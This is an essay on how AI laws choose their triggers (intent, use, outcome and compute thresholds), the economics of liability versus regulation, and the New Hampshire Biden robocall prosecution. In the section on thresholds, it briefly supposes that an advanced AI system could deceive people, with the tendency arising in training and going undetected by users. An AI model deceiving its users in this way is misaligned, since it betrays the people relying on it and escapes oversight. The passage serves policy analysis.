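# Intent-based, use-based and outcome-based triggers in AI rules

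## What triggers an AI rule, and how triggers are judged

A legal rule applies only when a particular fact, called its trigger, is present. For example, a death triggers inheritance tax, and driving on a road triggers its speed limit. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in their triggers. Some apply when a person meant to deceive, some when anyone uses AI in a given setting such as a campaign advert, and some only once somebody has suffered harm. A newer group applies to companies that have trained very large models, however people later use them. The choice of trigger affects who can enforce a rule, how easily people can evade it, and how much harmless conduct it covers.

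### The parts of a rule

Minnesota's law on election deepfakes shows how a trigger fits with the rest of a rule. A deepfake is realistic synthetic or altered media showing a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, disseminating one is a crime only under certain conditions. The person disseminating it must know it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is, and the depicted individual must not have consented. The deepfake must also be intended to injure a candidate or influence an election, and it must be disseminated within 90 days before a party's nominating convention or after absentee voting has begun.

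Those facts are the trigger, and the duty is not to disseminate the item. Prosecutors can bring charges. Those who can ask a court for an injunction are the attorney general, county and city attorneys, the depicted individual, and a candidate whom the deepfake injures or is likely to injure. The penalty starts at up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine or both, and rises to five years, $10,000 or both for a repeat offence within five years. A candidate for state or local office who is guilty also forfeits the nomination or office.

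Legislators can change any of these parts without changing the others, so it helps to debate them separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, draft a trigger for laws on large AI developers but take no position on the duties, because the same trigger could impose light or heavy ones. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, likewise scores enforcement and sanctions separately from what a law regulates.

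A rule's trigger is usually a proxy, a measurable fact that stands in for the danger the rule is meant to prevent. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, separates this trigger, the rule's "factual predicate", from the justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen has age as its predicate and responsible driving as its justification, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Most of the trouble with AI triggers comes from similar mismatches between the proxy and the danger.

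### Four kinds of trigger

An **intent trigger** depends on a person's state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. An example is Minnesota's phrase "with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result."

A **use trigger** applies when someone uses or offers AI in a stated setting, regardless of intent or outcome. Wisconsin has one for campaign adverts. The official analysis in the Wisconsin Legislature's *SB644 SSA1*, a version of the state's labelling bill, lists three conditions, none of which concerns anyone's state of mind: a political committee or party pays for the communication, it contains synthetic media, and it advocates for a side.

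A rule with an **outcome trigger** applies only when a stated harm or effect has occurred. For example, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

A **threshold trigger** applies when a measured quantity passes a set value. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. More loosely, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Computing operations are usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The number of FLOPs used to train a model measures its training compute.

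Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give some idea of how common each type of trigger is outside the United States and China. They sorted 127 prohibitions, some binding and some only guidance, by target, and counted 90 aimed at a use of AI, 24 at a capability and 13 at an outcome. They had no separate category for intent, and they found no prohibition that sets a capability threshold for when it takes effect.

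Statutes also combine triggers, as the EU AI Act does with an outcome and a compute threshold. A serious incident triggers the Act's reporting duty, but only for providers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

### The ladder of mental states

"Intent" is used loosely for several things that a prosecutor might have to prove. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that many US states have drawn on, ranks them. The table applies the Code's definitions to whether a person who posts a fake clip is answerable for deceiving voters. The lowest level requires no mental state.

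| Rung | What the law asks | The person who posts the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Was the result their conscious object? | wants voters to believe it |
| Knowledge | Were they practically certain of the result? | posts for laughs, but is sure voters will believe it |
| Recklessness | Did they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk? | sees that voters may well believe it, and posts anyway |
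| Negligence | Should they have been aware of that risk? | never thinks about it, though a reasonable person would |
| Strict liability | Nothing about their mind | labels it clearly, and a stranger crops the label off |

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default. A person who avoids confirming a fact still counts as knowing it if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not.

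One statute can require different mental states for different elements. Minnesota requires only recklessness about whether the item is a deepfake, but purpose with respect to the election. The original wording covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that the item was a deepfake, which is a negligence standard. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA, replaced those words with "reckless disregard". A supporter who carelessly forwarded a clip, honestly believing it was real, could have met that part of the old test but does not meet it now.

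Criminal law rarely imposes liability without proof of fault. The Code confines what it calls absolute liability to minor violations, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears". Civil law uses strict liability more freely, making people pay for harm without proof of fault. An outcome trigger in an AI law can therefore require proof of negligence, or require no proof of fault.

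### Before harm and after it

Lawyers call rules that act before harm *ex ante* and rules that act after it *ex post*. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) gives a medical example of each. The US Food and Drug Administration checks a device before doctors use it, and malpractice law assigns fault after a patient is harmed. The two can interact. Under earlier rules, the agency's approval of a high-risk device could shield its maker from some later claims.

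Threshold triggers apply early and outcome triggers apply late, but use and intent triggers are harder to place. Schwab and colleagues rightly observe that an evaluator can test a capability before release, whereas authorities can enforce rules on uses and outcomes only after misconduct or harm. But misconduct can come before harm. An unlabelled advert breaks a labelling rule on the day it runs, even if it misleads nobody. The Minnesota offence is complete once someone distributes the deepfake, even if it changes no votes, and a court can issue an injunction earlier still, against someone "about to violate" the law.

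Rules that apply before harm occurs depend on someone foreseeing it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system, so some law must be ready to apply afterwards. Its examples are the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and a proposed AI Liability Directive that was never adopted. Both responded to the difficulty injured people have in getting evidence about an AI system. Economists also compare the two approaches, and in their account, whether it costs less to act before or after harm depends on factors such as who knows most about the risk.

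### Three tests

**Enforceability** is whether an authority or claimant can detect a breach and prove each element at a bearable cost. Drafters tend to neglect detection. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. Among the rest, over half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection. These figures describe only the written rules, and police may notice breaches that no statute requires them to look for, but a ban is weak if it depends on somebody happening to complain.

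Triggers also differ in what an enforcer has to prove. Schauer compares a police officer who enforces a speed limit of fifty-five miles per hour with one whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving". The first officer has to find out how fast a car was going, while the second has to decide what safety requires each time and defend that decision.

**Evasion** is a change in conduct or paperwork that keeps someone outside the trigger while the risk remains. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) note that if a statute defines AI narrowly, a bad actor can produce the same lie with a different tool. Thresholds can also be evaded. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer can stay under a training-compute threshold and still reach frontier capability, for instance by giving the finished model more computing power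 when it answers questions.

**Overbreadth** means catching conduct that does not pose the danger the rule targets. Gardner and Cleland note that a broad definition of AI could cover photo editing and even autocomplete. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's House Bill 1709, a 2025 proposal against discrimination by AI systems. It defined a "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

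In American law, "overbreadth" also has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with ordinary over-inclusion. Courts mostly tolerate ordinary over-inclusion. For example, a careful fifteen-year-old cannot have the driving age struck down. But under the First Amendment's overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a whole statute if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may lawfully reach. The challenger may even be someone whose own speech the state could have punished under a narrower law. Over-inclusion that courts would tolerate in a licensing rule can therefore invalidate an election deepfake law.

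Schauer adds that making an exception to a rule asserts less authority than extending it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can readily let in a guide dog, but it asserts more authority if it stretches the rule to keep out a bear. Similarly, prosecutors can decline to charge a harmless satirist, but they cannot charge someone whom the words of a criminal statute leave out. Broad drafting with lenient enforcement works poorly for speech, even though this difference seems to favour it, because people who cannot count on the prosecutor's restraint may keep quiet.

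### One audio clip under each rule

Suppose a volunteer for a state senate campaign uses a free voice-cloning tool to make a 40-second clip in which the rival candidate seems to promise a donor a public contract. She posts it on her own account nine days before the election, after absentee voting has started. She doesn't label it as AI-generated, and nobody pays her for it.

Under an intent rule like Minnesota's, the prosecutor must first show who was behind the account. The prosecutor must then prove that a reasonable person would believe the clip, that its production depended substantially on technical means, that the candidate did not consent, and that the date falls within the period the law covers. Since the volunteer made the clip herself, it is easy to prove she knew it was fake. Her aim is harder to prove because she may call the clip a joke, and the prosecutor will have to argue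 from the timing, or from her messages if anyone can get them.

The same words also cover a supporter of the rival who reposts the clip, without asking the candidate, under the heading "this is fake, look what they are doing". She knows it is a deepfake and hopes to influence the result, but nobody would want to punish her. The statute's only express exception is for broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's material. A skilled mimic could record the same forty seconds without breaking this law, because the definition excludes impersonation by a person. Minnesota can still enforce the statute because a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to suspend it during a lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). Seven months later, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law on AI adverts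 against one political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

Wisconsin's use rule would probably miss the volunteer's post, because no committee paid for it. If a labelling rule covered every election post, the official would not have to prove what the volunteer wanted, only that AI substantially produced the clip and that the label was missing. Proving AI's role might still require the tool's records or a forensic examiner. The rule would also cover many more harmless posts, including those with a synthetic narrator reading out a candidate's true voting record, a speech that a supporter has dubbed into Spanish, or the cloned voice of a candidate who lost her own to illness. The people behind these posts could comply easily by adding a label, but so could the volunteer, and her lie would then not breach the labelling rule. Wisconsin's label reads "Contains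 content generated by AI", and StateScoop's *Wisconsin requires labeling of AI-generated materials in campaign ads* reports a penalty of up to $1,000 per offence for omitting it.

An outcome rule has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The candidate, or an official acting for the public, must prove a harm and show that this clip caused it. The secret ballot makes it nearly impossible to prove that the clip cost the candidate the election, so damage to the candidate's reputation is a more realistic claim. The rule never covers posts that hurt nobody, which is its main attraction. If liability is strict, though, it can still cover blameless people, such as the person in the table whose label a stranger cropped off. Any judgment also comes after the vote, and the volunteer may lack the assets to pay it.

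A threshold rule such as SB 53's depends on how much compute the developer used to train the model behind the volunteer's tool, so the official has nothing to prove about the volunteer. A voice-cloning model can be tiny by frontier standards, so the developer probably owes no duty either. The rule doesn't regulate posts, so it covers no harmless ones. Lowering the threshold enough to reach the tool would make the rule overbroad by covering harmless models, including those that speak for people who cannot.

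### Why thresholds are a separate kind

Intent, use and outcome triggers apply only after somebody has done something with AI or been harmed by it, whereas a threshold can apply to a model that nobody has misused or that is not yet finished.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Regulators commonly use thresholds. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, without waiting for one to fail.

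The case for acting this early in AI is that some dangers start before anyone uses the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if an advanced system turns out to deceive people, the tendency will have arisen in training, and users, who may be its victims, will generally be unable to detect it. A rule triggered only by use then puts the burden on people who can do little about the problem. The argument is strongest for harms too large to repair afterwards, and weak for harms such as a fake audio clip.

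The drawback is that the trigger is less closely tied to the danger. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, risk varies continuously, while a threshold is a single cutoff. Legislators end up basing that cutoff on whatever they can measure, and outsiders may be unable to check the measurement. According to the same report, when New York let companies decide for themselves whether a rule on AI covered them, the result was widespread "null compliance".

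Some thresholds cannot be measured early. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A legislature that wants to govern how companies choose their training data cannot sensibly base that duty on the number of users, because a company would learn that the rule covers it only after training is over.

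## The economic case for acting before or after harm

Economists judge a legal rule by the total cost of the harm that still happens, the precautions people take, and enforcement. By this measure, either an early or a late trigger can cost less, depending on the circumstances. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when each does. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares two ways of controlling accidents. Liability makes injurers pay for harm they have caused, so it has an outcome trigger. Safety regulation tells people in advance what to do, so its trigger has to be something other than harm, such as a use or a threshold.

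### Who knows, who pays, who gets caught

Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between regulation before harm and liability after it. One is whether the people creating a risk understand it better than the authorities do. Liability lets those people choose their own precautions, which works well if they know the danger. An official has little idea whether a particular tree will fall on a neighbour's garage, but may know far more than a farmer about whether an insecticide causes cancer.

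Another consideration is whether the injurer can pay. A person or company is "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes, and liability for more than it owns gives it no further reason to be careful. The injurer may also never be sued. The cause of harm can be hard to trace, as with a lung cancer that might come from a workplace, X-rays or natural causes, and some harms are so widely spread that no single victim would bother to sue. The last consideration is administrative cost, which tends to favour liability because courts get involved only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to check careful and careless firms alike.

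Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put everything except administrative cost into algebra. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society wants the level of care that minimises

*x + p(x) · h*

A firm with assets *y*, which faces a probability *q* of being sued if it does harm, will instead minimise

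*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Unless a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, an accident costs less in the second expression than in the first, so the firm takes too little care. A more dangerous firm still takes more care, but only up to the point where the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator who can't observe each firm's *h* has to set one standard for all firms, and the best one suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

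In Shavell's illustration, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The best uniform regulatory standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than this standard if each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, or if each has $70,000 and victims sue 65 percent of the time. Regulation does better if each firm has $60,000 and victims sue 50 percent of the time.

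In the first two cases, combining a standard with liability works even better and lets the regulator relax the standard. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard falls to $70. It affects only firms whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the others spend more than that standard requires. The dollar amounts are invented, but the conclusion has been influential: a modest minimum standard combined with liability is usually better than either alone.

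### Preventing acts, punishing acts, punishing harm

A decade later, Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorted legal methods by when the law intervenes, the type of sanction, and who starts enforcement. This splits "regulation" in two, because the law can prevent an act or punish it afterwards. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives examples. A fence round a reservoir prevents pollution. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers punishes an act, even if there is no fire. Damages in tort law, the branch of civil law that covers accidents and other wrongs, punish harm.

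AI rules fall into the same groups. Requiring a company to get a licence before releasing a model would be prevention, and so is an injunction against someone about to post a deepfake. Wisconsin's fine for leaving off a label and Minnesota's deepfake offence punish acts.

Two of the earlier considerations largely determine the best stage for the law to step in. The less the state knows about how dangerous an act is, the later it should step in, because the harm itself is evidence of danger. Shavell suggests that if officials can't tell who will misuse a gun, it may be best to punish people who brandish one but not those who only carry one. Weak sanctions are a reason to step in earlier. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only the harm, the person needs assets of at least 500 for the expected penalty to match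 the benefit, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the law is certain to punish the act, assets of 50 are enough.

Punishing acts whether or not they cause harm means dealing with many more cases. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge all the conduct that might lead to an ordinary tort, they would have at least a thousand times as many cases. He describes much of this discussion as "frankly conjectural", but it is hard to dispute that the number of cases would rise.

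Outcome triggers also help with detection. The victim of a car crash usually knows who hit them and has a reason to come forward if they can collect damages. Nobody has the same reason to report an unlabelled campaign advert that misled no one. This may explain why, as Schwab and colleagues found, rules on acts often don't specify who will notice a breach.

### A precaution worth $400,000

If an AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 million, so the developer ought to spend $400,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk. But if the developer has only $100 million, it can lose no more than that in court. Its expected liability is then $100,000, and it saves an expected $300,000 by skipping the precaution.

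The developer would need assets of $400 million before liability alone persuaded it, even if a successful suit were certain. If victims could trace the harm to it only half the time, it would need $800 million. Below a 40 percent chance of a successful suit, no amount of wealth would be enough, because even a firm able to pay the full $1 billion would expect to lose less than $400,000. A rich company can also evade an outcome trigger, but not the other kinds, by running the project through a subsidiary with too little money to pay a judgment, if the courts respect the separation.

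Now suppose the law fines any developer that skips the precaution, and inspectors catch one offender in five. To deter the developer, the fine must exceed $2 million, since 20 percent of $2 million is $400,000, the cost of the precaution. The developer can easily pay a fine of that size, so the threat is effective. If liability also stays in force, a fine of a little over $1.5 million is enough, because the precaution also saves the developer $100,000 in expected liability. The chance of detection would have to fall below 0.4 percent before the necessary fine exceeded the developer's assets.

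But the same fine applies to a second developer whose project has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same harm.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $1 billion of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Net gain to society from taking it | $600,000 | a loss of $300,000 |
| Expected liability with assets of $100 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
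| Choice under liability alone | skips it | skips it |
| Choice under a fine of more than $2 million | takes it | takes it |

Liability alone produces the right result only for the second developer, who is low-risk, and the fine only for the first, who is high-risk. With one developer of each kind, the fine is worth having because it gains $600,000 from the first and wastes $300,000 on the second. If there are more than two low-risk developers for every high-risk one, the fine costs more than it saves, even before the cost of inspections. If detection depends on inspecting one project in five, a thousand high-risk projects require two hundred inspections, whereas liability would produce about one lawsuit.

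A regulator who knew each project's risk could avoid the waste by setting the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. The fine would be $5 million for the first developer and $500,000 for the second, who would rationally skip the precaution and risk paying it. So punishing acts before harm is overbroad in this example only because the regulator does not know each project's risk.

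### What intent adds

The example doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Economists do consider intent, but mainly as evidence of how likely an act is to cause harm and how hard the offender will try to escape detection. People who want a harmful result choose the method and moment most likely to bring it about, and those who know they are doing wrong tend to hide it.

Suppose a fake clip of a candidate would do $10,000 of damage if voters believed it. A careless supporter reposts it under her own name, with a 5 percent chance that voters believe it and a 50 percent chance that the authorities identify her. Dividing the expected harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of $1,000. Someone else releases the clip on the eve of the vote from a throwaway account, with a 50 percent chance that voters believe it and a 10 percent chance of detection. The same formula gives a fine of $50,000.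 Many people couldn't pay that, which is one reason the law uses prison for deliberate wrongs even though prison costs society far more than a fine.

Shavell explains the punishment of attempts along similar lines. Criminals are often hard to catch and have little money, so punishing only those who succeed would deter too few of them. He also notes that an ordinary car accident is usually left to private lawsuits, while a driver who flees may face criminal charges because finding the driver takes public effort.

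On this view, intent is another proxy, worth proving only where it helps show how great the danger is. Intent is strong evidence of danger when a person spreads a fake clip, but much weaker evidence when a developer's model causes a disaster that nobody at the company wanted, since the chance of such an accident depends on the model and its safeguards.

### The cost of precision

A more precise rule could address the second developer's complaint, but precision has its own costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when its content is settled. Louis Kaplow, another economist at Harvard Law School, calls a law a rule if its content is settled before people act, as with a speed limit, and a standard if a court supplies the content afterwards, as with "reasonable care". Either kind can be simple or detailed. Rules cost more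 to write, but standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what a court would say, and the court then has to decide. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often. On detail, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) considers how finely a law should distinguish between kinds of behaviour, given what it costs to draw and apply the distinctions.

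In the example, exempting the second developer saves $300,000, but telling the two developers apart costs money. If each must pay $50,000 for a risk assessment, the assessments cost $100,000 in total and the more precise rule is worth it. If they cost more than $150,000 each, a rule with no exemption is cheaper. Mistakes also matter, because wrongly clearing the first developer loses the $600,000 that the precaution would have gained. A threshold based on training compute ignores most of what separates a dangerous project from a safe one, which makes it both cheap to apply and crude.

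Only a few companies build frontier models, so the cost of writing a detailed rule is spread over few cases. The rule may also soon be out of date. Both points favour a standard. But if courts decide what the standard requires only after a billion-dollar accident, developers have little guidance when they most need it. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because it applies only when harm occurs, and infers that courts should examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. It therefore seems sensible to combine the two, with a blunt rule setting the minimum and courts making finer distinctions in the few cases that end in harm.

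### Do developers know the risk better?

Developers have the test results, training data and usage logs, so they know more than any regulator about most aspects of a particular model. Governments may know more about dangers that depend on the outside world, such as how close a terrorist group is to building a weapon. Shavell extended his economic model to a similar case, in which each firm knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows a danger common to all of them. If firms underestimate the common danger, liability produces even less care than in the original model, but if they overestimate it enough, regulation may be unnecessary.

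But the model treats what each side knows as fixed, and much of the knowledge about frontier AI doesn't exist until someone investigates. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that society relies heavily on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He concludes that tort liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse". A company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to run a test that could reveal a danger, because a victim's lawyer could show the results to a jury. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to investigate before harm occurs.

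This seems to me the most serious problem with applying Shavell's first consideration to AI.

Liability may discourage the party with better access to the facts from collecting them. A rule that requires testing can produce that information.

Sometimes neither side knows the risks in advance, as with the harms in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that emerge only in use. An outcome trigger then has the advantage that everyone can learn from an accident, but this is worthwhile only if the accident is small enough to recover from.

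### Can the injurer pay, and can the victim find them?

Frontier developers are far richer than the firm in the example, so they could pay for most accidents, but not for a catastrophe. An essay in Noema argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance. At $10 million a life, the bill would be $10 trillion, and a developer with $100 billion could pay only 1 percent of it. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $1 billion but the developer's expected liability only $10 million. Liability would then give the developer no reason to buy a precaution costing between $10 million and $1 billion. People who misuse cheap tools become judgment-proof at much lower levels of harm. The campaign volunteer, for example, cannot pay for the damage her clip does.

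Traceability varies even more. A candidate can easily find a fake clip of herself but may never learn who made it. A patient harmed by a medical AI system knows which hospital treated them but may be unable to show whether the software, the doctor or the data was at fault. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that the best liability rule depends on what the case record can show, and that developers can design what the system records as well as what it recommends. In Shavell's terms, a developer can partly choose its own *q*. A duty to keep logs, which applies before harm, would therefore make liability after harm work better.

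Some contributions to harm are too remote to support a lawsuit. A post by LawAI, a legal research organisation, gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its training methods. Rivals catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. A court could hardly hold the first developer liable for the harm that results.

Administrative cost favors acting after harm for some AI rules and before harm for others. Checking millions of posts for labels is expensive, and most of the posts are harmless. But supervising a handful of frontier developers costs little compared with the harm they might do.

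### The argument over frontier AI

Legal scholars draw opposite conclusions from these facts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" and say that if forced to choose, we should probably pick administrative regulation. Gabriel Weil disagrees, arguing that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost and that liability deals with that problem directly. His argument is strongest where nobody in government knows which precautions work, because a liability rule doesn't have to specify them. It is weakest for harms too large for any company to pay for, which he accepts ordinary damages cannot cover.

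Recent economic models complicate the choice by adding features that Shavell left out. AI often reaches the public through firms that build on another company's model, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines making the model provider liable for accidents at those firms. Liability gives the provider a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also cuts profits, which leaves less money to spend. Either effect can be larger, partly because the provider may pass its liability on through higher access fees. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, asks whether developers or the businesses operating their systems should be liable when a system makes things up. It finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system.

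*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the timing of release and the level of liability as a joint decision. A developer can keep a tool from attackers for a while so that others have time to prepare. A longer delay supports liability at least as strict as a shorter one does, but it also postpones the benefits to everyone else, so a short delay with partial liability is sometimes better. This applies Shavell's case for combining regulation and liability to the release of AI tools, where the early restriction and the later payment each affect how strong the other should be.

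There is less agreement about whether obeying the early rule should protect a company from later lawsuits. Shavell thinks that in general it should not, because regulators can't specify every sensible precaution. A hotel that has installed sprinklers, for example, should still have a reason to clear oily rags out of its cupboards. Schwartzstein and Shleifer disagree for activities whose benefits to society exceed the profits of the firms involved. They argue that fear of litigation may discourage too much of this activity, so compliance with a safety standard should reduce a firm's liability or, in some situations, remove it. For AI, the choice between these positions depends on whether the benefits that developers don't capture are larger than the risks they don't bear, and neither is easy to measure.

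## Intent as a trigger

Intent is good evidence of danger when a person has chosen to spread a fake, but an enforcer has to prove it without observing it directly. "Intent" can mean several things, and how hard it is to prove depends on which one the law requires.

### Acting, deceiving and causing a result

Suppose a man phones voters and plays them a politician's cloned voice. He intends the act if he means to place the calls and knows what he is playing. He intends to deceive if he wants voters to believe that the politician is speaking. He intends a further result if he wants the calls to change what they do, such as making them stay at home on election day. A comedian may intend the act without intending to deceive, and a prankster may intend to deceive people without caring how they vote.

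Without a confession, a prosecutor has to infer each intention from circumstances. Payments, instructions and test recordings show that someone meant to act. Choices that make sense only if the audience is fooled, such as a false caller ID, show an intent to deceive. Evidence of a further aim comes from the wording, timing and choice of audience, what the person stood to gain, and how they behaved afterwards. This last inference is the least reliable, because someone could tell the same lie to swing an election, embarrass a rival or make a point about deception.

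Many AI rules depend on whether a person had an aim beyond the act itself. Minnesota's deepfake law is one example. Texas's AI act bans discrimination by AI only when someone intended it.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. The message was, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Steve Kramer, a political consultant, has admitted arranging the calls, so the proceedings that followed test what an enforcer can prove about a person's intent when nobody disputes what they did.

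The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. A street magician he knew turned the script into audio for $150, using software from ElevenLabs. Kramer sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that makes automated calls, which had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. The caller ID showed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was treasurer of a group asking people to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot.

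The argument was about Kramer's motive, since he plainly meant both to act and to mislead people about who was calling. He told investigators, "I don't do anything by accident," and he said he wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer one.

The consultant says he wanted to warn people about AI. The Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reports that he told the court campaigns were using AI with too little regulation and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. He called the robocall "my one good deed this year".

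Kramer's choice of number gives this story some support, because someone who hoped the trick would go unnoticed would be unlikely to use Sullivan's. He says he chose it because he knew she would alert the police and the press, and she did report the calls to the attorney general's office the next morning. But his behavior after the calls counts against the story. The morning after them, he texted the magician a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh". The magician says Kramer told him the calls could not be traced, and that he was asked to delete their emails. Kramer took public responsibility only five weeks after the calls, three days after the magician had identified him. This evidence is not conclusive, because a man who had meant to raise the alarm might also panic once the police were looking for him.

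Kramer may also have had a political motive. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. The Phillips campaign denied any part in the calls, and Kramer said the campaign knew nothing about them.

### Two charges with different mental elements

In May 2024 the state indicted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 counts of each charge, one for each of 13 voters who received the call. By the trial there were 11 counts of each.

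The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression* defines the suppression offence as "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by means of deceptive or misleading information. Because an attempt is enough, the prosecution need not find a voter who stayed at home. The word "attempting" also creates the main difficulty for the prosecution, because a person attempts only what they are trying to do. The state therefore had to prove both a deception and the aim of keeping people from voting.

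The impersonation offence is much simpler. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Provisions for Purity of Elections*, it applies to anyone who places a phone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". The section specifies no mental state, whereas a nearby section on forged letters requires that the person know the letter is false and act with the purpose of influencing votes. Prosecutors alleged that Kramer acted knowingly, but they did not have to prove that he wanted to affect anyone's vote.

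At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar and threatened not to seat its delegates, though it later relented. Kramer said in his defence that he therefore regarded the primary as a meaningless straw poll and could not have been trying to influence a real election. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude this evidence. Ramer reports in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that she refused because Kramer's understanding of the party's actions was relevant to his motive and intent. She told jurors that the state had held its primary as the law defines it, but left them free to disagree.

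Whether such a belief can excuse anyone depends on what it is about. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Principles*, a mistake of fact can excuse a person if it means they lacked the mental state the offence requires. A mistake about what the law prohibits excuses them only if they relied on an official source, such as a statute or a court decision. Kramer would have had no defence if he had only thought that the suppression law did not cover party primaries. He had a better defence if he sincerely thought there was no real vote to miss. The two beliefs are hard to tell apart, and he had reason to claim the second.

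The prosecution relied on signs of a guilty conscience. Kramer had paid the magician through his father's account and invented a client's name when he emailed a company involved in the calls. The defence replied that the message never told anyone not to vote. One recipient, a retired lawyer, asked, "How else would one take it?" Sullivan testified that Kramer later phoned her to say his intentions were good and that she did not believe him.

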